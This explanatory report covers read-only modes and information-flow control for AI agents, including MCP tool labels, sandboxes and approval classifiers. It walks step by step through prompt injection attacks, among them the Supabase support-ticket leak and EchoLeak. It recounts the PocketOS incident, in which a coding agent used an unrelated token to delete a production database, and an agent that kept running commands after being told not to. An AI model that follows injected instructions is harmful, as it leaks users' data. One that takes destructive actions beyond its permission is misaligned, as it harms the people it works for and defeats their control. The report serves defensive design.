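Some evidence supports the second explanation. Yao and colleagues examined the code of servers from the same registry and looked for tools that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimated that 70% of these tools had no destructive label and did not ask for confirmation. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88%, and the sample was of public code repositories, not running servers. Even so, the 3.1% is probably a poor guide to how many tools can do damage.

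A client that applied MCP's defaults would be less easily misled, because it would also treat unlabelled tools as potentially destructive. At least 29% of the tools in the census would then count as potentially destructive.

Trofimov and Novikov asked each server for its list of tools but didn't call any of the tools. The census therefore recorded only how tools were labelled, and a tool that deletes files would count as read-only if its author had labelled it that way.

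### Whether tools do what their authors claim

Checking a tool's behaviour means examining its code or running it. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers with the descriptions that the model reads when it chooses a tool. They didn't check annotations, but the same author usually writes both the description and the annotations, so an inaccurate description is a reason to doubt the read-only label too.

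Their program collected each tool's code, including the functions it calls, and gave it to a language model with the tool's description. It asked the model to compare the two twice, once looking for agreement and once for conflict. If the answers differed, the program used a third prompt to decide between them. Asking both ways was sensible because the model missed many problems when asked only to confirm agreement and raised many false alarms when asked only to find conflicts.

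The program found that 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total, had descriptions inconsistent with their code. These tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools.

The researchers checked the program by reviewing 200 of the tools it had flagged and 200 of those it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the passed ones were not. Because the program passed far more tools than it flagged, it probably missed more tools than it wrongly flagged, so the true rate may be slightly above 9.93%.

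Most of these inconsistencies would not turn a read into a write. Most commonly, the description promised something the tool could not do. Undisclosed side effects accounted for 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 470 tools (2.5% of the whole sample). The number of tools that make hidden changes could be lower, because the category also covers data leaks and heavy use of computing resources, or higher, because each tool is counted only under its main fault.

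Individual cases show how such a tool could mislead an agent or its operator:

- The author of one tool described it as executing SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database. The code accepted any SQL and saved the resulting changes.
- Another tool was supposed to save some generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions.
- A third placed orders on a financial exchange. Its description promised that the user would have to approve each order, but the code submitted orders directly.

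These authors may not have meant any harm. A programmer may write the description first and never build the approval step, or add a feature later and forget to update the text. MCP's rule about untrusted servers deals mainly with dishonesty rather than honest mistakes like these.

Yao and colleagues provide more direct evidence about wrong labels. In the 25 applications they studied, 60.7% of pairings of an application with a destructive tool had no enforced approval by default. They calculated that this would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user before running any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairings involve destructive tools that have one of those labels and no confirmation step of their own. Including destructive tools that the researchers' search program missed raises the 5.4% to at least 10.6%.

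Some of those labels may be accurate. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an email only adds something. A developer could fairly label an email tool as non-destructive, but Yao and colleagues count it as destructive because nobody can recall the message. An operator who wants no writes at all should therefore check only `readOnlyHint`, even if `destructiveHint` is false.

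The calculation gives fairly good reason to use labels despite their faults. Wrong labels would let some destructive calls through, but far fewer than most applications let through now. The main drawback would be more questions for the user. Among harmless tools that the search program had flagged as possibly destructive, the user would have to answer a question in 82.6% of combinations, up from 32.5%.

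A label can also become wrong after someone has checked it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, and two in five had done so silently. Another 370 servers kept their name but moved to a different internet host. The registry keeps no version history of the tool definitions that clients depend on, so an operator who approved a tool may have no easy way to notice if it later does something else.

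### How a label becomes a rule

Some companies have built real restrictions on top of these labels. Google Cloud lets its customers write a deny policy, a rule that blocks certain actions regardless of what other permissions would allow. The policy in its documentation applies to everyone, and the permission it denies is the one needed to call an MCP tool. A condition then limits the denial to tools without a read-only label:

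`api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false`

When an agent calls a tool, Google Cloud looks up the tool's `isReadOnly` attribute. If the attribute is missing, Google Cloud uses the first `false` in the condition as the value. It then compares the value with the second `false` and, if they match, refuses the call and returns an error. The table shows the result for four imaginary tools.

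| Tool | Label | Value compared with `false` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a project's databases | Read-only | true | The deny rule does not apply |
| Deletes a database | Not read-only | false | Google Cloud refuses the call |
| Lists a project's databases | None | false | Google Cloud refuses the call |
| Deletes a database | Read-only, by mistake | true | The deny rule does not apply |

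The third row shows that the policy works as an allow-list. It blocks any unlabelled tool, even a harmless one, so a forgotten label inconveniences the customer but doesn't lose any data. The block happens outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

The fourth row shows the weakness. The enforcement point works correctly but still allows the deletion, because it has no information about the tool except the label. The agent would still need ordinary permission to delete the database, which is a good reason to restrict its account as well. Such labeling mistakes are probably less common on Google Cloud than in the MCP registry, because the policy covers only tools from Google Cloud's own servers, so Google has some control over the labels.

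GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode based on the same idea. According to a GitHub guide, a user adds one line to the server's settings, and the agent can then read code and discussions but cannot change the code. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* quotes the source code for this mode, in which a filter removes every tool whose `ReadOnlyHint` is false or missing. The agent gets a shorter list of tools, rather than an error when it tries to use an excluded one.

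The Model Context Protocol project reported in March 2026 that about 17% of users had turned this mode on, but didn't explain why the others hadn't. Many presumably want the agent to write code and open discussions, which is much of what people do on GitHub, and others may not know that the mode exists. More broadly, the project says that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation steps as an annoyance and prefer to isolate the agent, while large companies want more annotations than MCP currently offers.

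GitHub's guide adds that VS Code doesn't ask permission before running these tools because they make no changes. This is reasonable if the labels are right, but a tool wrongly labeled read-only gets past both protections, because the filter keeps it and VS Code runs it without asking.

Both systems also have to apply one label to a whole tool, which doesn't suit a tool that runs whatever SQL the agent writes. Labeling it read-only may let a deletion through, but without the label the agent cannot use it even to count orders. NIST avoided this problem by classifying operations instead of commands.

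HTTP has a similar gap. A program sending a long search query often has to use POST, and other software then can't tell that the request only reads data. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that maintains the web's protocols, proposes a separate method for such requests and defines it as safe. Other software could then recognize the request as a read without examining the query, but the server would still have to treat it as one.

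### Labels and independent tests

A write-blocker's maker also claims that the device stops writes. The difference is that NIST and other laboratories test the device independently. Their testing revealed the fault with WRITE 16, which the manufacturer's description would not have revealed.

MCP annotations have no established equivalent to write-blocker testing. Trofimov and Novikov and Afsar collected labels without calling the tools to see what they changed, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues read code without running it. The MCP project has a group working on annotations, but under its charter the group can only make recommendations.

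Many tools labelled read-only could be tested the way NIST tests write-blockers. The tester could set up an account with known contents, call each tool with a wide range of inputs, and check whether the account changed. The tester should also record what the server sends to other systems, because an unchanged account, like an unchanged hash, would not prove that the tool is safe. Tools are harder to test thoroughly than disk commands, because an input can be any text and a tool may reach services the tester cannot inspect.

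Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that registries could require evidence that a tool's description matches its code before listing it, especially for tools that can do serious damage. This would give operators better evidence than the tool author's word, but only for the version that was checked. A company that runs its own copy of a server can keep using that version until it has tested the next one. If another company hosts the server, that company can change the code at any time without changing the label.

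## Data leaks through an agent that mostly reads

An agent can give away a company's data even when its read-only mode works perfectly, because copying a record doesn't change it. Security engineers distinguish *integrity* (nobody alters data without permission) from *confidentiality* (nobody reads it without permission). A write-blocker protects a disk's integrity but not its confidentiality.

Two formal models from the 1970s deal with these aims separately. Both assign levels to data and to the people or programs that use it.

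- The Bell-LaPadula model, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Department of Defense, protects confidentiality. One of its rules is "no write down": a program working with secret data may not write to a less secret file, because people without clearance could then read the secrets there.
- The Biba model, which Kenneth Biba developed in 1977, protects integrity. One of its rules is "no write up": a program may not change data that ranks as more trustworthy than the program itself.

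A write-blocker applies Biba's rule in an extreme form. The evidence disk ranks above everything else, so no program on the examiner's computer may write to it. The blocker does not apply the Bell-LaPadula rule, so the same computer could email everything it reads from the disk to a stranger.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases and an MCP server through which agents can use them. In 2025 a group called General Analysis demonstrated how an outsider could use that server to steal data. Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes the attack, which works as follows:

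1. The attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the tickets using an account with full rights, which is exempt from the database's rules about who may see which rows.
4. The agent follows the instructions. It reads a private table of access tokens and copies them into the attacker's ticket as a new message.
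5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

The developer had asked only for a list. The agent's single write added a message to a ticket and damaged nothing. A support agent might make the same kind of write hundreds of times a day for good reasons.

Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had already described the general pattern. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

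- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Users often create this combination by accident when they connect an agent to several MCP servers. Supabase's server provided all three by itself. Willison points out that its read-only mode would have removed the third, because in this attack the data left through a write to the database.

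Supabase replied in September 2025, in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, that there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way. The company also denied that MCP bypasses the database's row-level rules, but conceded that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. The lack of reports is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show that no leak had happened, because a victim might see only an ordinary query and one more message in a ticket.

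Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now recommends turning on read-only mode by default. This mode runs queries through a read-only database account. But in its reply, Supabase still calls prompt injection "the number one concern" in that mode, and its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data a business depends on.

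That advice removes the first of Willison's conditions, since an agent that works only on invented or anonymized records has little worth stealing. It suits a developer building an application, but it doesn't help a company that wants an agent to answer real customers, because that agent needs their real records.

### Reads that send data out

Read-only mode would have stopped the Supabase attack only if the agent had no other way to send data out. The mode covers one server, and the agent may have a separate tool for opening web pages. If the agent answers customers directly, its replies can also leak data. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless and lists requests to other services, images that load automatically, and links for the user to click.

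Opening a web page can leak data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if an attacker tricks a model into opening a web address that contains private information, the attacker can read that information in the website's logs. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background.

HTTP counts a GET request as safe, which is correct with respect to integrity. But *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) counts every web request as an outgoing action, even a GET request, because the server can store what the address contains. The paper cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents.

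A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, showed that an external read could leak data from a widely used product. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, the security group Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The attack started with an email containing instructions for Copilot. Private data then left in a request for an image that loaded automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything.

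INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let an unauthorized attacker "disclose information over a network" and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) titles it an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. Neither official description mentions altered data. An enforcement point that refused only writes would not have stopped Copilot from reading the email or the image from loading.

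Microsoft disclosed another flaw in Copilot's chat feature that August. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists it as information disclosure too, with a severity of 8.2, but doesn't describe how the data could leak.

### Closing particular routes

Companies have tried to block the routes that attackers use. Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, alongside filters for malicious text and requests for the user's consent. This blocking doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but like any block-list, it can't stop methods that aren't on the list.

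OpenAI uses something closer to an allow-list. A separate program, which has no access to users' conversations, records addresses that it finds on the public web. The agent may open an address automatically if that exact address is in the record. If it isn't, the agent has to try another website or the user sees a warning. OpenAI also considered letting agents open only well-known websites, but many of those sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might stop reading them.

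This works because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If an attacker's instructions add a customer's phone number to an address, the resulting address probably won't be in the record. According to *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI also applies the check to searches in its research agent and to page visits in its Atlas browser, and may show the user exactly what information would be sent.

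Such designs can still have gaps. In *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, Willison praises how Anthropic built Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent leaks, but reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in it in 2026.

### How information-flow control works

Closing routes one at a time does not solve the basic problem. A request to a public website is harmless if the agent has read only public pages, but it may leak confidential data if the agent has just read the payroll. Because the request looks like an ordinary read in both cases, a control has to account for what the agent read earlier, which a write-blocker never needs to do.

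Information-flow control does this by labelling data and restricting where it may go. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

1. **Label the data.** Everything the agent receives gets one label for integrity, such as trusted or untrusted, and another for confidentiality, such as public or a list of permitted readers.
2. **Carry the labels forward.** Anything the agent produces takes the strictest combination of the labels on its sources. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.
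3. **Check before acting.** Before each tool call, a program outside the model compares the labels with a policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

Suppose Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are the people on both lists:

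{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent must ask before sending Marco the reply. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply automatically. This example involves an ordinary mistake by a helpful agent rather than an attacker, and the same check catches it.

The integrity label is meant to stop attackers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. The first lets an agent take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. The second lets it send data only to people allowed to read it. A system can require an action to satisfy both policies or just one of them. If either is enough, the agent can still send private data to an outsider, but only when no untrusted text could have caused it to do so.

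This would have stopped the Supabase attack. The ticket came from a stranger, so reading it would have made the agent's context untrusted. Reading the tokens would also have made the context private. Sending a message that the ticket's author could see would then have violated both policies. The same reasoning applies to EchoLeak if the system treats the image's server as a public destination.

### Which tasks flow control blocks

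Flowsh applies these policies to a shell. The text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do, so Flowsh monitors the command as it runs. It records each file the command opens, sends each web request through a checkpoint, and holds file changes separately until it has checked them.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office and programming tasks, running each task three times with the model GPT-6.2 Sol. They grouped the tasks by the data each required. The table shows how many runs the agent completed when nobody was available to approve actions that Flowsh blocked.

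| Data the task requires | May the agent contact a public website? | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted, some of it private | Yes | 15 of 15 |
| Some of it untrusted, all of it public | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Some of it untrusted and some private | No, unless the site may read the private data | 6 of 27 |

Nearly all the disruption occurs in the last group, where the agent meets the first two of Willison's conditions and Flowsh has to restrict the third. Many useful tasks are in this group, including most of what a support agent does. The agent completed 21 of those 27 runs when a person could approve blocked actions.

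In the runs without approvals, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached the model, while all 51 attacks succeeded against an agent with no restrictions. The researchers assumed that an attacker would control everything the model wrote after reading the malicious text, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection.

The agent completed 88% of all runs with Flowsh when approvals were available, and 96% without restrictions. Flowsh required 1.2 approvals per completed task. Without it, a person would have needed to approve 6.7 actions per task to get the same assurance. Flowsh made these tasks take about 25% longer and use about 50% more tokens (the units of text that determine much of a model's running cost).

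These figures assume an approver who refused every action caused by an attack and allowed all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people approve about 93% of requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Fewer requests should help, but Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people make better decisions with Flowsh.

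### Keeping the agent's context clean

Labels become stricter as an agent reads more, so an agent that reads one email from a stranger may be unable to do much afterwards. A computer security scheme from 1969 had the same problem. Any file that someone opened took on the highest level of secrecy then in use, so a dictionary became secret once someone writing a secret report had checked a spelling in it.

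Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that delays this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, FIDES stores the emails under a name, and the main model sees only the name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The main model then sends the summary without reading it. An attacker's email could make the summary wrong or empty, but could not make the main model send it to someone else.

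Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what an email contains. FIDES can then limit the second model to answering yes or no, for example on whether the sender is asking for a meeting, so the answer is too short to contain an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injection attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded, whether or not the agent used FIDES. But the researchers had marked every field that an AgentDojo attack used as untrusted, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. A company would have to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

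The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. On the messaging tasks, they cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 93% to 20%, while FIDES reached 48%. Many banking tasks failed because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the checks couldn't distinguish those instructions from an attack. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a stronger model of the time did better with FIDES.

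Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons make flow control look worse than it is. An unprotected agent gets credit for every task it finishes, although a cautious company would make a person approve many of its actions. They found that even basic flow control could reduce approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks.

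Their own agent also knows the policies in advance and can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email has approved whatever the agent does because of it.

### Labels and indirect leaks

Microsoft has worked with GitHub to add the labels to GitHub's MCP server, which labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Trusting everything in a private repository is convenient but not always safe, since an employee may paste a stranger's text into a discussion there. For other servers, Microsoft offers a program that sits between the server and the agent and adds the labels. To use it, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that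 works out its labels, and choose or write a policy.

MCP's annotations are an easier starting point. Microsoft suggests always allowing tools labelled by their author as read-only and limited to a closed domain. A read-only tool that can reach outside systems would run only if all its inputs were public. Unlike a plain read-only mode, this rule treats external reads differently from ordinary ones. It depends on the annotations being right, and many tools have none.

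Data can leak even when every label is perfect. Costa and colleagues track data that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and then opens one of two public web pages, depending on whether the report forecasts a profit. The request contains none of the report's text, but someone who controls both pages might still learn the forecast. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something private, which the researchers consider too restrictive. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) mentions another form of flow control that measures how much information escapes, so a system could allow a small leak and stop a large one.

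## Coding agents and the PocketOS deletion

Coding agents are harder to restrict than the forensic agents in the SANS competition. Most of the forensic finalists worked without a general shell, but a coding agent usually needs one to run and test the programs it writes. It may also need the internet to install software or manage a company's cloud services. Several coding agents therefore have a mode in which they study a project and propose changes without making them.

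### How the modes work

Some limits on a coding agent are only instructions to the model, such as a developer's rule in a project file that the agent must never delete data. Anthropic explains that such instructions influence what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Other limits come from the application around the model, which can refuse a tool call or ask the user first. The operating system can also refuse an operation while a command is running.

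OpenAI's Codex relies heavily on the operating system to limit what the agent can change. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox built on Seatbelt on macOS, and on bwrap and seccomp on Linux. When a command tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the change. The same limits apply to any program the command starts, so they hold whether the agent uses a standard delete command or a script it has just written. In this respect the sandbox resembles a write-blocker, because it acts on the operation itself and doesn't have to predict a command's effect from its text.

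Claude Code's plan mode combines an instruction with checks by the application. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the mode tells Claude to research and propose changes, and that Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Claude may still run shell commands to explore the project, and some of these can change files. By default, a second model, the classifier, reviews these commands if it is available. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command not on its built-in read-only list. If the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions in a terminal session, almost none of these checks apply, even during planning.

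The table compares these two modes with the ones that developers normally use for writing code.

| Mode | Files | Commands | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, read-only | Can read; needs approval to edit | Need approval | Needs approval |
| Codex, workspace-write | Can edit the project and temporary folders; needs approval elsewhere | Routine commands run in the sandbox | Off unless the user allows it |
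| Claude Code, plan mode | Can read; edits normally wait until the user approves the plan | The classifier or the user reviews commands that may make changes | Commands that use it get the same review |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Can edit most of the project | The classifier reviews most commands that are not read-only | The classifier reviews requests and normally allows those that only read |

Claude Code also has an operating-system sandbox for shell commands, which works independently of auto mode. According to Anthropic, a permission mode such as auto mode determines whether Claude has to ask before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs.

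Even a good sandbox restricts only some of what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the read-only setting as one that "keeps local command execution read-only". A tool on another company's server doesn't run as a local command, so Codex handles it separately and can ask for approval if the tool is labeled as having side effects. This protection depends on accurate labels. A read-only mode also lets the agent read files, which may contain passwords.

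OpenAI provides a command that runs a program inside the sandbox and logs what the sandbox blocks. Like NIST's operational tests, it covers only the operations that the user tries.

### Why developers leave read-only mode

An agent in read-only mode can find a bug but cannot fix it, so Claude Code's plan mode is a stage that ends when the user approves the plan. At that point, Claude Code usually offers continuing in auto mode as the first option.

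OpenAI similarly recommends read-only mode for a folder without version control and workspace-write for one that has it, presumably because version control lets a developer undo bad edits. In workspace-write, which OpenAI calls the "default low-friction mode" for local work, the `.git` folder that holds the project's version history is still read-only, so the agent has to go outside the sandbox's limits to record a new version.

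Approval requests also become tiresome, and both companies now let a second model handle many of them. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and in recent versions it is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. OpenAI offers automatic review as an option and uses it for its own work. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that automatic review keeps routine work moving. The company also requires the sandbox and restricts which internet addresses Codex can contact.

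Claude Code's classifier makes judgements that a write-blocker doesn't have to make. By default, it should block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and the deletion of stored data that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name. It should allow Claude to read credentials from a project's settings file and send them to the service they belong to. The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so an attacker's text in a web page can't reach it directly through them. But it can still be wrong, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

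If a user states a restriction in conversation, such as "don't push", the classifier will treat it as a reason to block. The restriction may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. Deny rules apply in every mode, but a rule about a shell command matches the command as written and could miss another command with the same effect.

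Developers can also turn the protections off. Codex has a full-access mode that removes the sandbox. OpenAI suggests using this mode inside a Docker container if the Linux sandbox cannot run there, which leaves the container as the main barrier. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, the cloud company Railway hosted its production database. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, was using the code editor Cursor, with an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

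AI Incident Database's *Cursor*, a page listing incidents that involve the editor, dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. Some reports give the 25th, including Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), but that was the Saturday on which Crane published an account of it. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the following sequence:

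1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes, and found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. An API lets programs control a service, and a token is a kind of password for it. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains.
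4. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, and the backups went with it. The whole thing took nine seconds.

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports the central part of this account. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API carried out the request immediately. The details of the task, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure rest mainly on Crane's account.

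The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge advises caution in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* because the chatbot supplied some of the details.

The guess at least fits how Railway organizes storage. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in a particular environment. The agent's request specified a volume ID but no environment.

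One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive *git* commands, which affect a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule did not cover this deletion, because the agent used a web request to a hosting company. The agent acknowledged that deleting a database was worse than anything the rule mentioned. A written instruction can have the same gaps as a block-list, and it also depends on the model to obey it.

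### The outage and the recovery

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses using PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, the newest then available, and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

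Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. That figure may be the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then, customers were working again, but with large gaps in their data. Crane complained that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the missing data.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. In a statement for Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026), Railway's Sarah Bedell blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought someone was already working on the case.

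Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work, and blamed Railway even more for its powerful tokens, its immediate deletions and the way it stored backups. Bedell described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. But Abdelwahab accepted that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious, and announced changes to how the API deletes data. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

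Many readers blamed Crane, who had kept a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere. Those criticisms are fair, but Railway's design made both mistakes easier to make and more damaging.

### Would a read-only mode have helped?

A read-only mode enforced outside the model would probably have stopped the deletion. Codex in read-only mode, for example, would have needed approval to run the command or contact Railway. A mode that only instructed the model would have been much weaker, since the agent ignored the instructions it already had.

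Crane doesn't say in the post which mode Cursor's agent was in. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News claimed that Crane had said elsewhere that it was in plan mode, but this is unconfirmed. Crane does cite an incident from December 2025, after which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a serious bug in how the editor enforced plan mode. According to Crane, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

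The bigger difficulty is that PocketOS was using the agent to get work done, and if the task involved changing the test environment, a developer would have had to leave read-only mode for the agent to finish it. Codex's workspace-write mode would still have helped, because it blocks network access by default. But a developer who wanted the agent to manage a Railway test environment would have had to allow requests to Railway.

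A rule based on internet addresses could not have distinguished the deletion from harmless requests, because Railway's API uses GraphQL, a format in which programs normally send reads and writes to the same address. The agent sent its request by POST, which an ordinary read might also have used, so only the request's contents showed that it would delete a volume.

Claude Code's current classifier might have blocked the request, because it should stop an agent from deleting stored data that the agent didn't create. But the classifier is part of Claude Code and does not come with the model. PocketOS used an Anthropic model in Cursor, another company's editor, so Cursor would have had to provide its own checks.

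### A read-only database account or a narrower token

A read-only database account would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Such an account protects against malicious SQL queries, but the agent sent its request to the hosting company, asking it to delete the storage underneath the database. The request therefore never went through the database's permission checks.

A narrower token might have prevented the deletion, depending on how its access was limited. Railway's *Public API* lists account tokens, which can do anything the user can do across all their projects, as well as tokens for one workspace or for one environment in a project. Crane's claim that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful is therefore too strong. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS's token had account-wide access and that a narrower type was available.

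If the agent had found only a token for the test environment, Railway should have rejected a request to delete production data. But Crane had made the token to manage domains for the company's services, and a token for that job might well have belonged to the production environment, where the domains customers visit would normally be.

Such a token could still have deleted the volume. In *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, a post on Railway's forum, the customer 0xsikipon complains that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes but cannot rename them. This is one user's report, but it suggests that Railway's project tokens limit where someone can act more than what they can do there. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Crane asked for tokens limited by operation as well as by environment, and this part of the criticism still seems right.

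The missing permission to rename volumes also shows why people end up with broad tokens. 0xsikipon says the only workaround is a token for the whole workspace or account. A developer who uses one to rename a volume then has to store a much more powerful credential.

### A delay on deletion

A delay would have let PocketOS cancel the deletion, because Crane noticed it quickly. According to the post, Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

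Railway already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but only for deletions made in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. The API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee explained that the recovery period covered only dashboard deletions. The API therefore skipped the delay whether or not the request came from an agent.

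After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked about the problem, and Railway confirmed that both ways of deleting a volume now had the same grace period.

Delaying the deletion of volumes is probably the best of these remedies for a company that wants agents to make changes, because nobody has to predict which deletions are mistakes. But someone has to notice a mistake in time, and a company that closes for the weekend might not notice a Friday afternoon deletion before the volume is gone on Sunday afternoon. The delay also doesn't prevent an agent from overwriting the records inside a volume.

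Crane also wanted Railway to require confirmation, such as typing the volume's name. Several commenters on Hacker News objected that an agent determined to finish its task would type the name or send a second request. That problem affects any confirmation the agent can complete itself. Sending the confirmation to a person's phone, another of Crane's proposals, would avoid it as long as the agent can't read the phone's messages.

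### Separate backups

A recent backup outside Railway wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but it would have let PocketOS recover without waiting for Railway. PocketOS would have lost only the changes made since that backup, not three months of reservations.

Crane thought that Railway's backups could not serve this purpose because they were in the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation warned that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". But according to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Some copy must have survived, since Railway recovered the data. Still, a backup is of little use to a customer who cannot find or restore it when people are waiting for their cars on a Saturday morning.

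The safest backup is one that no credential within the agent's reach can delete. Storing it apart from the volume isn't enough if the same token can delete both. Railway's API includes a request for deleting a backup, so an agent with account-wide access could delete the backups even if they didn't disappear with the volume.

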